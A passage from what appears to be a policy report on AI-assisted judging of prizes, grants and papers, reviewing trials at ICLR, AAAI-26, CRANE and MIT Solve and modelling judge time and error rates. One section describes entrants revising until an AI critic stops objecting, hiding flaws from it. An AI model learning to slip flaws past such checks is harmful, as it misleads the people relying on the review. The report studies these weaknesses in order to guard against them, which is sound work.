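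The average number of misses is the same, but in the second case the panel has a one-in-five chance of getting no warning at all. The ten entries would also look stronger than entries whose flaws the critic can see. The panel would treat the ten alike and its judges might agree about them, so measuring consistency or inter-rater agreement would not reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI safety researchers can make a similar mistake when they treat related results as independent and become too confident in their overall conclusion.

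Organisers could look for blind spots beforehand by writing a few dummy entries with known flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs in programs. This would reveal only the kinds of flaw the organisers thought to plant. Judges might catch others by reading a random sample of entries without critiques.

### Entries polished against the critic

Entrants can also have an AI critic review their drafts before submitting. This often benefits everyone, since fixing a real flaw improves the proposal, but it changes what the panel can learn from the critic.

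In the invented prize described earlier, the critic made a convincing objection to 40 of the 50 flawed entries and 15 of the 50 sound ones, so an entry that drew no convincing objection had a 22% chance of a fatal flaw. Now suppose every entrant revises until the critic has no convincing objection left. Of the 40 flawed entries that drew one, entrants fix the flaw in 20 and only hide it from the critic in the other 20. The revisions improve the pool, which now has 70 sound entries instead of 50. But none of the 100 entries draws a convincing objection, so the critic no longer helps the panel tell them apart. A judge who still assumes a 22% chance of a fatal flaw will be too trusting, because the chance is now 30%.

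In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic had to learn alongside the solver. This gives some reason to worry about using a fixed critic in a contest where entrants adapt, though the effect should be weaker there because entrants make far fewer attempts than a model does in training.

To make it harder for entrants to exploit a model's weaknesses, an organiser could tell them that it will use AI critiques but choose the model and instructions after the deadline. This gives only partial protection, because different models share many weaknesses, and it makes the rules less transparent. Letting entrants answer the critique would make up for some of the lost transparency but give the panel more to read.

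### Safeguards and what they cost

**Recording a verdict before reading the critique** preserves an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced and lets organisers see how often critiques change verdicts, and in which direction. It probably won't stop judges from trusting the AI too much. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still grew more confident in its mistakes. AI judges call for similar caution. Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown is not a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct. Recording a verdict first also means that judges must read every entry properly before they get any help. If each first verdict takes three minutes to record, 90 entries add four and a half hours per judge.

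**Using critics from different developers.** Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses were independent, only 4% of those flaws would escape both critics. With the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found between AI judges' errors, about 7% would, still far below 20%. But judges would have twice as many critiques to read and more false alarms. If each critic objects convincingly to 30% of sound entries, with the same correlation, about 47% of sound entries would draw at least one convincing objection. A panel could limit the extra reading and false alarms by using the second critic only on entries close to the cut-off.

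**Limiting the length of critiques.** At 150 words each, critiques of 90 entries total 13,500 words, which takes less than an hour to read. The evidence for a limit comes mainly from Kenton and colleagues' AI judge, with weaker support from the human judges who seemed to favour longer arguments. A short critique can point out that the two-key proposal never defines "irreversible", but it may not have room to explain a flaw that depends on several parts of a long technical plan, so judges should be able to ask for a fuller explanation.

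If an AI critic must support each claim with a quotation from the entry, a simple text search can catch invented quotations before a judge sees them. Choosing the right passage is harder. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, most of the human judges' mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, mainly by choosing bad quotations. A strict quotation rule would also exclude objections about what an entry leaves out, since there is no passage to quote. The critic could label these as omissions, but a judge would then have to search the entry to confirm that the point is missing.

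## What happened when conferences, journals and funders added AI reviews?

Conferences and funders have tried AI reviews on tens of thousands of real submissions. Most were scientific papers and grant applications, which contain more checkable facts than a prize essay. But like essay judges, the reviewers had no answer key, and their decisions mattered to the applicants. The trials differ mainly in how much they left to AI, from only commenting on what human reviewers had written to rejecting applications that no human had read.

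### AI comments on human reviews at ICLR 2025

The best-controlled trial took place at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They offered AI feedback on none of the reviews in the first group, half of each paper's reviews in the second, and all of the reviews in the third.

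The AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, not on the papers. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and a fifth formatted the result. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new objections, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

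In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% applies only to cases where reviewers used the feedback. Authors' replies were also 6% longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group.

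Acceptance rates hardly changed. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. With groups this large, a gap of about two points would have been statistically significant, so a big effect on the number of acceptances is unlikely. The feedback could still have changed which papers were accepted. If a prize always has six winners, counting them can't show whether an aid affected the judging, so organisers would have to compare who won, for example by having two panels judge the same entries, one with the aid and one without.

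A prize panel could use this kind of feedback on its judges' written reasons. If a judge wrote only that the two-key proposal "makes too many assumptions", AI feedback could prompt the judge to name them. At ICLR, the feedback cost about 50 cents per review. But it gave reviewers more work, and those who revised after receiving it added 80 words on average.

### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

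AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI review the papers themselves. It received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation.

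The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the paper's mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as reviews that revealed an author's identity, and a person inspected the serious cases. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

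To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference. A second model then judged whether each review identified the flaw.

| Kind of planted flaw | Caught with one simple prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
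| Significance | 26% | 45% |

A panel that pastes entries into a chatbot will therefore probably get much worse critiques than one that builds a process with several stages. Even the full system was weakest on significance, which is a large part of what a prize panel has to judge. Its significance stage found 82 of the 154 significance flaws, but the final review included only 69, so some good objections seem to have been lost when the system combined its findings.

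Authors, reviewers and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. They rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated human reviews better at keeping minor issues in proportion and at avoiding technical errors and unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

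Among the reviewers and committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. When asked whether the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 13.8% said that it had and 55.6% said that it had not.

If two reviewers each have an independent 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one will do so on about a quarter of papers. But a changed view doesn't always change the verdict. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so AAAI had no control group for testing whether the reviews affected acceptances.

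Senior committee members could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers to drop after the first phase, but authors could reply only if their paper passed that phase. A mistaken AI objection could therefore have counted against a paper before its author could reply. A prize panel that uses critiques to cut its list would have the same problem unless it first got a reply from the entrant or a second AI.

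In written comments, people complained most often that the AI reviews assessed novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained that long reviews full of minor points gave them more work. The pilot replaced no human reviewers, so the AI reviews added to the committee's reading.

### Are AI reviews better than human ones?

The AAAI survey compared AI with ordinary conference reviewers, some of them recruited in a hurry for a committee that had nearly tripled in size. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human reviews from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays experts to comment on draft papers before the authors submit them to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington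 that the rapidPeer reviews were among the best they had seen.

The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, first with only the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers, and then with a specially written prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews on topics it had already identified as relevant to each paper. Former journal editors also judged a sample of the pairs of AI and human reviews without knowing which were AI-written.

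The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because an AI judge might prefer AI writing, King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' verdicts are especially helpful here because two models can share a bias even if they come from different companies.

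This is good evidence that AI can now give authors better comments than well-paid experts do, but weaker evidence that it can help judge a prize. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and to help the author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a standard. A prize judge has to decide whether an entry meets a standard, and may find one decisive objection more useful than thirty helpful suggestions. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

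Two recent comparisons of human and AI reviews had conflicting results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were human rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

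These results may be compatible, because the first study looked at the points that reviews raised and the second looked at editors' ratings of the reviews' quality. Clear, well-organised reviews that make similar points about every paper could do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Such repetition would be a serious weakness for a prize panel, since the judges need to know what is wrong with each entry.

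*CMU Paper Reviewer*, a project page for an AI reviewing tool, reports a test in which expert scientists judged each point in a review separately. GPT-5.2, an older model than the one King and Worthington used, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. In a comparison of three public tools, the project's own tool raised 4.7 points per paper, and 95.5% of them met the benchmark's standard (its precision). The other two raised 11.1 and 18.6 points, with precision below 60%. The tools differ in more than length, but judges in a hurry would be better off with five mostly sound objections than with nineteen they have to sort through.

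### AI scores for grant applications

Grant applications resemble conceptual proposals more than finished papers do, because they describe planned work. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had AI models score 2,267 British applications from 2023 and compared the results with experts' scores. To protect confidentiality, the models had to run on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers used fairly small open-weight ones. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

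| Experts | Average correlation between the AI and one expert | Average correlation between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The AI agreed with reviewers almost as closely as they agreed with one another. It agreed with panel members much less closely than they agreed with one another, but this comparison is uneven because panel members saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. The AI did not see those scores and comments, or the proposal sections on the team and the costs.

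Agreement was low in absolute terms too. A funder that used the AI's scores to pick the better of two applications would agree with the experts' average scores only 57% to 61% of the time. The AI's scores were also bunched together. In one funding call, reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 out of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while the AI's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder would have to use the AI's ranking, because a cut-off designed for human scores would let too many applications through.

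Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores could help to find the weakest applications for quick rejection. The AI's scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. By a rough calculation that assumes both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a funder that rejected the half that the AI scored lowest would lose about 32% of the applications that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. Rejecting half at random would lose 50%. Today's best models may well do better, but even a correlation of 0.5 would mean losing about 16%.

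### When AI decides which applications get a reader

CRANE, the cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, tried rejecting half the proposals. In June 2026 it invited proposals for a share of about £580,000. On the call's web page, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, CRANE welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals". Its suggested topics included how people can keep meaningful control when they work with AI. In the full call document, CRANE (2026) warned that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking.

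Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to hold its panel meeting in early September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before anybody read them, to the dismay of academics. On 5 October, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would review all the applications again.

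CRANE had warned applicants about AI, but they could reasonably have expected it to help human reviewers rather than replace them. If only an AI has read an application, no reviewer is accountable for rejecting it. But the outcry doesn't show that the AI picked the wrong half. CRANE could find out by having reviewers score every application without knowing which ones the AI had rejected, then counting how many of those deserved funding.

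Funders can use AI to sort applications without letting it reject any by itself. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses AI to identify the lowest-scoring proposals and sends them to human experts for a quick review. This saves less time than rejecting them outright, but the experts can rescue a good proposal. However, the experts may read these proposals less charitably if they know why they received them. La Caixa could reduce this bias by mixing in some high-scoring proposals without labelling them.

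*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) contrasts AAAI-26 with Agents4Science, a venue for papers written mainly by AI agents, where AI scores decided which papers advanced. It proposes an arrangement between the two, in which an automated check would turn back about a fifth of submissions and people would rank the rest. Its analysis assumes that the check is as accurate as one full review, an assumption organisers would need to test on their own submissions.

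| Case | What the AI produces | What can happen if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Comments on human reviews | The reviewer can ignore them |
| AAAI-26 | A review without a score | Readers can check it against the paper |
| La Caixa | Scores that select proposals for a quick review | An expert may rescue the proposal |
| CRANE, first round | Rejections | Nobody reads the application, so nobody notices |

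An AI that informs human readers can save time only if they decide faster, and neither conference trial showed that they did. Using AI to sort submissions saves time immediately, but the AI's mistakes are harder to see.

UKRI's own plans are more cautious than what CRANE did. On 10 September, about two weeks before the first report about CRANE, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications, partly to help halve processing times by 2031. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) explains that competition for grants has grown partly because AI makes applications easier to write and partly because money is tighter. UKRI will test a triage stage in which its staff, not an AI, can reject applications. It will also limit applications to some calls and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals.

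UKRI will first test AI-assisted assessment on past applications, comparing the AI's conclusions with the decisions that people made. This goes further than the European Research Council, which forbids reviewers to use AI to assess merit, but it puts no current applicant at risk.

The trial will show how often AI agrees with past panels, but not whether the AI or the panel was right when they disagreed. The AI might also recognise successful projects if its training data included the resulting papers. King and Worthington had a similar concern about work published after their manuscripts, and tested for it. A prize organiser could run the same kind of trial on last year's entries, preferably unpublished ones, before using AI on this year's.

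### What applies to entries without data

*Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026), an essay by an academic reviewer, reports on a study of 16,087 manuscripts from the life-sciences journal *eLife*. An AI system and human reviewers agreed on 81% of the results both assessed, and clearly disagreed on only 0.7%. They agreed most about claims based on data or citations, and least about inference or speculation. Conceptual proposals are largely inference, so a panel shouldn't expect the same level of agreement.

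AAAI's system was best at finding flaws in correctness, where it could run code and check formulas. It caught 76% of those flaws, compared with 45% of flaws in significance. An AI reviewing the two-key proposal could recalculate the odds and search for research on whether models from different companies share errors, but it couldn't test in a comparable way whether companies would keep the rule switched on. The 45% figure is probably the better guide to how many flaws an AI would catch in a prize essay, and even that may be too optimistic because AAAI's system could compare each paper with published work.

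King and Worthington's results should carry over better to essays in one respect, because they checked reviews' claims against the manuscript and a panel can check a critique against an essay in the same way. An AI that rarely misreads papers should be less likely to misread an essay, for example by objecting that the two-key rule lets the first system delete its backups. King and Worthington's sample also included purely qualitative studies and formal models, so the AI's success did not depend entirely on papers with data.

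The findings about how people respond to AI reviews depend less on the subject. Judges of essays will probably also dislike long critiques full of minor points, and entrants may object just as strongly if no person reads their work. It is harder to predict how often a critique would change a judge's mind. AAAI's reviewers could check many technical objections themselves, but a judge who can't check a forecast about AI companies might dismiss it or trust the AI too readily. The share who changed their view, 13.8% at AAAI, could therefore be higher or lower on a panel judging conceptual proposals.

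## Can a panel assess more entries and keep its standards?

Organisers can count the entries a panel assesses, but without ground truth they have to check its standards indirectly, by testing whether different judges usually prefer the same entries and whether each judge gives an entry similar ratings on different days. Researchers have recently measured both for research ideas, and experts did worse than a prize organiser might hope.

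### How often experts agree about AI safety proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated 135 short proposals for experiments in their field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in groups of three, with the three in each group answering the same question. Four raters gave every proposal in a group an overall score from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

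Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether one rater's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the raters in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would match half the time.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
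| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Raters agreed clearly more often than chance only when they had discussed a proposal and still felt strongly confident, which was the case in 58 of the 285 comparisons after discussion. A prize panel can't discard the other four-fifths, as a research team could, because it has to give those entrants a verdict too.

Baig and colleagues wanted a test set of clear cases, so they kept only strong-confidence pairs in which the rater's scores differed by at least two points. They also added pairs of proposals that answered different questions. They estimate that other raters agree with the preferred answer on about 77% of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs that another rater had scored in full, agreement was 83%. A panel's hardest decisions concern entries close to the cut-off. The filter removes close cases like these, so judges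 would probably agree on them less often.

The discussion transcripts help show what an AI aid could fix. Baig and colleagues used an AI to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% one rater had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A critique or a steelman that quoted the right passage or named the earlier work might settle many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how future AI systems will behave, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. An aid could show judges that they differ on these points, but it might not bring them closer to agreement.

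Baig and colleagues built the test set to find out whether AI models can judge proposals themselves. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the proposal the expert preferred in 60% of pairs, which is only narrowly better than chance with so few pairs. It scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and improved with longer reasoning. Newer models may do better, but a panel that had relied on Fable 5's choices would have gone against the expert 40% of the time, even in these clear cases.

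Fable 5 did worse on pairs that answered the same question, as entries to a prize often do. When given the question, it was right on 69% of the pairs from different questions and 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. It seemed to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although both it and the raters were told not to focus on that. This bias might not matter to organisers who want entries to stick closely to the prize's question.

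Low agreement also makes it hard to detect an aid's effect. In a separate comparison without discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues' raters preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. The two sets may have been equally good, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they might have produced the same result even if one set had been much better. Prize organizers who compared aided and unaided judges this way could easily conclude, wrongly, that the aid made no difference.

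Organisers may get a clearer signal by asking judges about particular arguments. When Cooper and colleagues discussed their ratings of critiques, they largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Two judges of the two-key proposal might agree that the objection about shared training data succeeds, even if only one wants to give the proposal a prize.

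### How often experts agree with themselves

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether scientists would rate the same idea the same way twice. They recruited 63 researchers at Duke University, who each rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. In a second survey, typically about three weeks later, the participants rated the same published idea and six new AI-generated ones. Nobody had told them an idea would be repeated.

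The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance, and the study doesn't establish that scientists become more generous over time. It does show that individual ratings are noisy. The reliability of the two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. A rating had to change by more than 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the scientist's opinion had changed.

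Suppose one judge's ratings of many entries were equally reliable and followed a bell curve. If the judge shortlisted the best tenth twice, a rough calculation suggests that only about 38% of the first shortlist would be on the second. A panel that averages several judges' ratings should be more consistent, but some of its verdicts would still change if it judged the entries again.

Zhang and colleagues also showed how a shift in ratings can make an AI system look better than it is. After the first survey, they adjusted an AI evaluator to match the scientists' ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points. Once they subtracted each scientist's own shift, the apparent gain disappeared. An organiser who introduces AI aids this year and compares the scores with last year's could mistake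 a similar shift for an improvement due to the aids.

### Counting the judge-hours

If a prize has 200 judge-hours and two judges each spend an hour on every entry, the panel can assess 100 entries. The contest figures here and in the calculations below are assumptions.

Now suppose the judges also read three critiques of each entry. At 10 minutes per critique, the middle of the range for Cooper and colleagues' experts, they spend 90 minutes on each entry and the panel covers only 67 entries. The panel could cover 100 again only if the critiques halved the time judges spend on everything else.

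Ten minutes per critique may be an overestimate for judges who have already read the entry, because the experts' times included reading the text. But even at three minutes, the panel would cover only 87 entries unless the critiques replaced other work.

AI-written critiques and debate probably won't save a panel much time if they only help judges understand the text. Baig and colleagues gave their raters 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and then another four minutes per proposal for discussion. The proposals were about 250 words long, which takes roughly a minute to read. The raters therefore had most of that time to decide what they thought, and an aid would have to shorten that part to make a large difference.

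A panel can save much more time by reading fewer entries in full. Suppose that both judges first spend 15 minutes on each entry with the help of critiques, then drop 60% of the entries and give the rest the usual 60 minutes. The average time per judge is 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes, so the number of entries the panel can cover is

> (200 × 60) / (2 × 39) ≈ 154

| Procedure | Average minutes per judge | Entries covered |
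|---|---|---|
| Full reading of every entry | 60 | 100 |
| Full reading with three 10-minute critiques | 90 | 67 |
| Full reading with three 3-minute critiques | 69 | 87 |
| First pass, then full reading of 40% | 39 | 154 |
| First pass, then full reading of 40% with three more 10-minute critiques | 51 | 118 |

Judges could get through the same 54 extra entries without AI by skimming each entry for 15 minutes and dropping 60%. The AI helps only if judges who use it drop fewer good entries in those 15 minutes, or drop no more of them in less time. Comparing an aided first pass with an unaided full reading would attribute to the AI time that any first pass saves.

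Fifteen minutes is also too short to read a 5,000-word essay, which takes about 20 minutes. Judges would have to rely partly on the critiques for long entries, so mistakes in the critiques would matter more than if the judges had read the whole entry.

### How many good entries a first pass can afford to lose

Covering 154 entries instead of 100 helps the panel find more worthy ones only if the first pass doesn't drop too many of them. If worthy entries are equally common in both cases, the panel comes out ahead as long as

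> share of worthy entries lost < share of all entries dropped − (first-pass time / full-reading time)

With these figures, the limit is 0.60 − 15/60 = 0.35. Dropping entries at random would lose 60% of the worthy ones, so the first pass is worth the time only if the judges do considerably better than chance.

The table assumes that one entry in ten is worthy. It leaves out mistakes in the full reading, which a first pass doesn't prevent.

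| Worthy entries lost in the first pass | Worthy entries that get a full reading | A worthy entrant's chance of a full reading |
|---|---|---|
| No first pass, 100 entries | 10.0 | 100% |
| 0% | 15.4 | 100% |
| 10% | 13.8 | 90% |
| 20% | 12.3 | 80% |
| 35% | 10.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 7.7 | 50% |

If the first pass wrongly rejects 20% of worthy entries, the panel still fully reads about 12 worthy entries instead of 10. This is better for a funder looking for good ideas. But a good proposal now has a one-in-five chance of being rejected after 15 minutes, when every entry used to get an hour. The panel can therefore assess more entries, but it becomes less reliable at recognising the worthy ones.

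Whether this entrant has grounds for complaint depends on what the panel would have done otherwise. If the panel had received the same 154 entries but had time to read only 100, chosen by lot, each would have had a 65% chance of a full reading. A first pass that loses 20% of worthy entries raises a worthy entrant's chance to 80%. The panel could also give all 154 entries 39 minutes each, which would treat them alike but leave less time for the difficult ones.

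A first pass can also make the list of winners look better. In the 20% case, about 49 unworthy entries get a full reading, compared with 90 when the panel reads 100 entries in full. If the panel wrongly accepts one in ten of the unworthy entries it reads in full, it accepts about five instead of nine. Organisers who look only at the accepted entries would see higher quality but not the good entries they lost.

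An aid that only made judges harsher would also look efficient. If critiques led judges to drop 69% of entries instead of 60%, the average time per entry would fall to about 34 minutes and the panel would cover 179 entries. The panel could not tell from the time records whether the extra rejections were correct.

A panel can cover even more entries if an AI drops some by itself. If an AI as accurate as the one in the study of British grant applications dropped 60% of a prize's entries, it would lose about 42% of those that the judges would have put in their top tenth. Because the first pass would take no judge time, the panel could cover 250 entries and still read nearly one and a half times as many of the best ones as it does now. But the best entrants that the AI dropped would have no human reader, as happened to applicants in the first round of CRANE's funding call.

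The rule for combining the judges' first impressions also matters. Suppose each of the two judges wants to drop 20% of the worthy entries, and their mistakes are independent. If one vote is enough to drop an entry, the panel loses 36% of worthy entries, just over the limit. If both judges must agree, it loses 4%. But if each judge wants to drop 60% of all entries and their choices are independent, they will agree to drop only 36%, and the panel will cover about 112 entries instead of 154.

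### What organisers have measured so far

Purdue University has reported one of the largest time savings. In 2026, its summer research programme for undergraduates had about 1,200 eligible applicants, who each submitted a statement of purpose of 500 to 2,000 words. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 scored every statement and quoted passages to support each score. One coordinator then went through the results in about four hours. Previously, the programme had to recruit and train a team of graders over several weeks.

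Four hours for 1,200 statements is 12 seconds each, slightly less than the 14 seconds the model needed. Even the shortest statements take about two minutes to read, so the coordinator could have read very few in full. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the model's scores with human scores only informally, which they list as a limitation. The programme saved time, but nobody measured how many strong applicants the model ranked too low for the coordinator to notice.

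*Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* analyzes 74,436 advertising and product ideas from 153 contests and estimates that AI could reduce the experts' evaluation work by 28.4%. The method combines language models with a model trained on the experts' past ratings and the clients' final choices. A prize in its first year has no such records, and past winners of a conceptual prize show only what earlier judges liked.

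The closest thing to a controlled trial within a prize competition took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people, including MIT Solve's staff and judges as well as students, to screen 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 competition on health equity. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or recommendations with written reasons.

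| What the screeners saw | Agreed with the AI overall | Also rejected entries that the AI would reject |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 38% |
| Recommendations | 73% | about 60% |
| Recommendations with reasons | 75% | 65% |

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds, such as not having a prototype, written reasons made no clear difference. But when it rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to review, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often if it gave reasons. This held for both experts and non-experts. The result is worrying for conceptual prizes, where most grounds for rejection are matters of opinion.

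Lane and colleagues had no answer key, so the rejections behind the 9 extra points could be deserved, mistaken or a mixture. In a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), they warn that written reasons may lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries that have high potential. Losing those entries would be especially harmful for a prize meant to find new ideas.

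The experiment also couldn't show a time saving, because a countdown gave screeners two and a half minutes per entry in all three conditions. They took about equally long in each. GPT-4 gave the screeners a verdict, which an AI critique doesn't have to include. Judges might be less likely to follow an objection that came without a recommendation.

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in a live competition to pass some entries, reject others and send the rest to staff. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 entries that the tool had passed or rejected by itself. People agreed with 70 of those decisions. In the other ten cases, the tool had passed eight entries that people rejected and rejected two that people passed. On a second look, the reviewers decided that the tool had been right about one of those two. They thought the other should have passed but would not have reached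 the semi-finals.

This is reassuring, and few organisers check their rejections at all. But MIT Solve gives only the total of 80, not how many of those were rejections. Two disputed rejections out of 60 would be a much better record than two out of ten. The audit also found that in 53% of the cases where the tool and the staff both rejected an entry, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong.

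MIT Solve also followed entries through later rounds, where human reviewers tended to give higher scores to those the tool had rated more highly. Later results are a useful check on the entries that pass a first screening, but not on those it rejects.

### A trial that a prize could run

No organizer of a prize for conceptual proposals appears to have published a trial that measures both judges' time and their standards. An organizer could run such a trial during an ordinary contest with a moderate amount of extra judging.

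The organisers would randomly assign entries to an aided panel or an unaided one. Both panels would use the same two-stage procedure, so that any difference comes from the critiques and not from having a first pass. Judges vary in harshness, so each should spend half the contest on each panel. Half the judges should start on the unaided panel, since people who have read many critiques may keep looking for the same flaws after the critiques stop.

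To measure whether judges recognise flaws, the organisers could write dummy entries in two versions, one flawed and one corrected. For the two-key proposal, they might write in the flawed version that AI systems from different companies never share faults, and in the corrected version that the systems can share faults and the proposal would only halve the risk. Each panel would see some flawed and some corrected versions, but never both versions of the same proposal. A good aid should widen the gap between the two versions' scores rather than lower both equally, which would only show that the judges had become harsher.

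Judges may not notice dummy entries. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for research projects without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and no selector noticed that an AI had written them.

Several entries should also be judged twice, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. If a judge sees an entry again after a few weeks, with a new title and in a different place in the pile, the organisers can measure how consistent the judge is. If both panels see the same entry, the organisers can also check whether similar entries are treated similarly. Individual ratings are too noisy to interpret, so the organisers should average over many judges and entries. Judges will probably recognise a memorable essay, so repeat judging is easier to run in the first pass than after a full reading.

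Finding out how many good entries the first pass drops takes the most judging time. The organisers would mix a random sample of dropped entries with entries that passed, and judges who had seen neither the critiques nor the earlier verdicts would read them all in full. In the assumed contest, reading 20 dropped entries would take 40 judge-hours, a fifth of the total available.

Even then, the sample might include none of the worthy entries that were dropped. If the first pass drops 92 entries and three of them are worthy, a random sample of 20 has a 47% chance of containing none of the three. With five worthy entries, the chance is still 28%. A panel that finds no worthy entries in the sample therefore can't reliably tell whether the first pass is losing 20% of them or 35%.

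The organisers can get more information per hour by planting good entries as well as flawed ones. They could ask past entrants for permission to use strong but unpublished entries, then count how many each panel drops. Sending 20 such entries through a 15-minute first pass with two judges takes 10 judge-hours. These entries are strong only in the opinion of an earlier panel, which may have had conventional tastes, so the organisers would still need the random sample to look for good but unusual entries.

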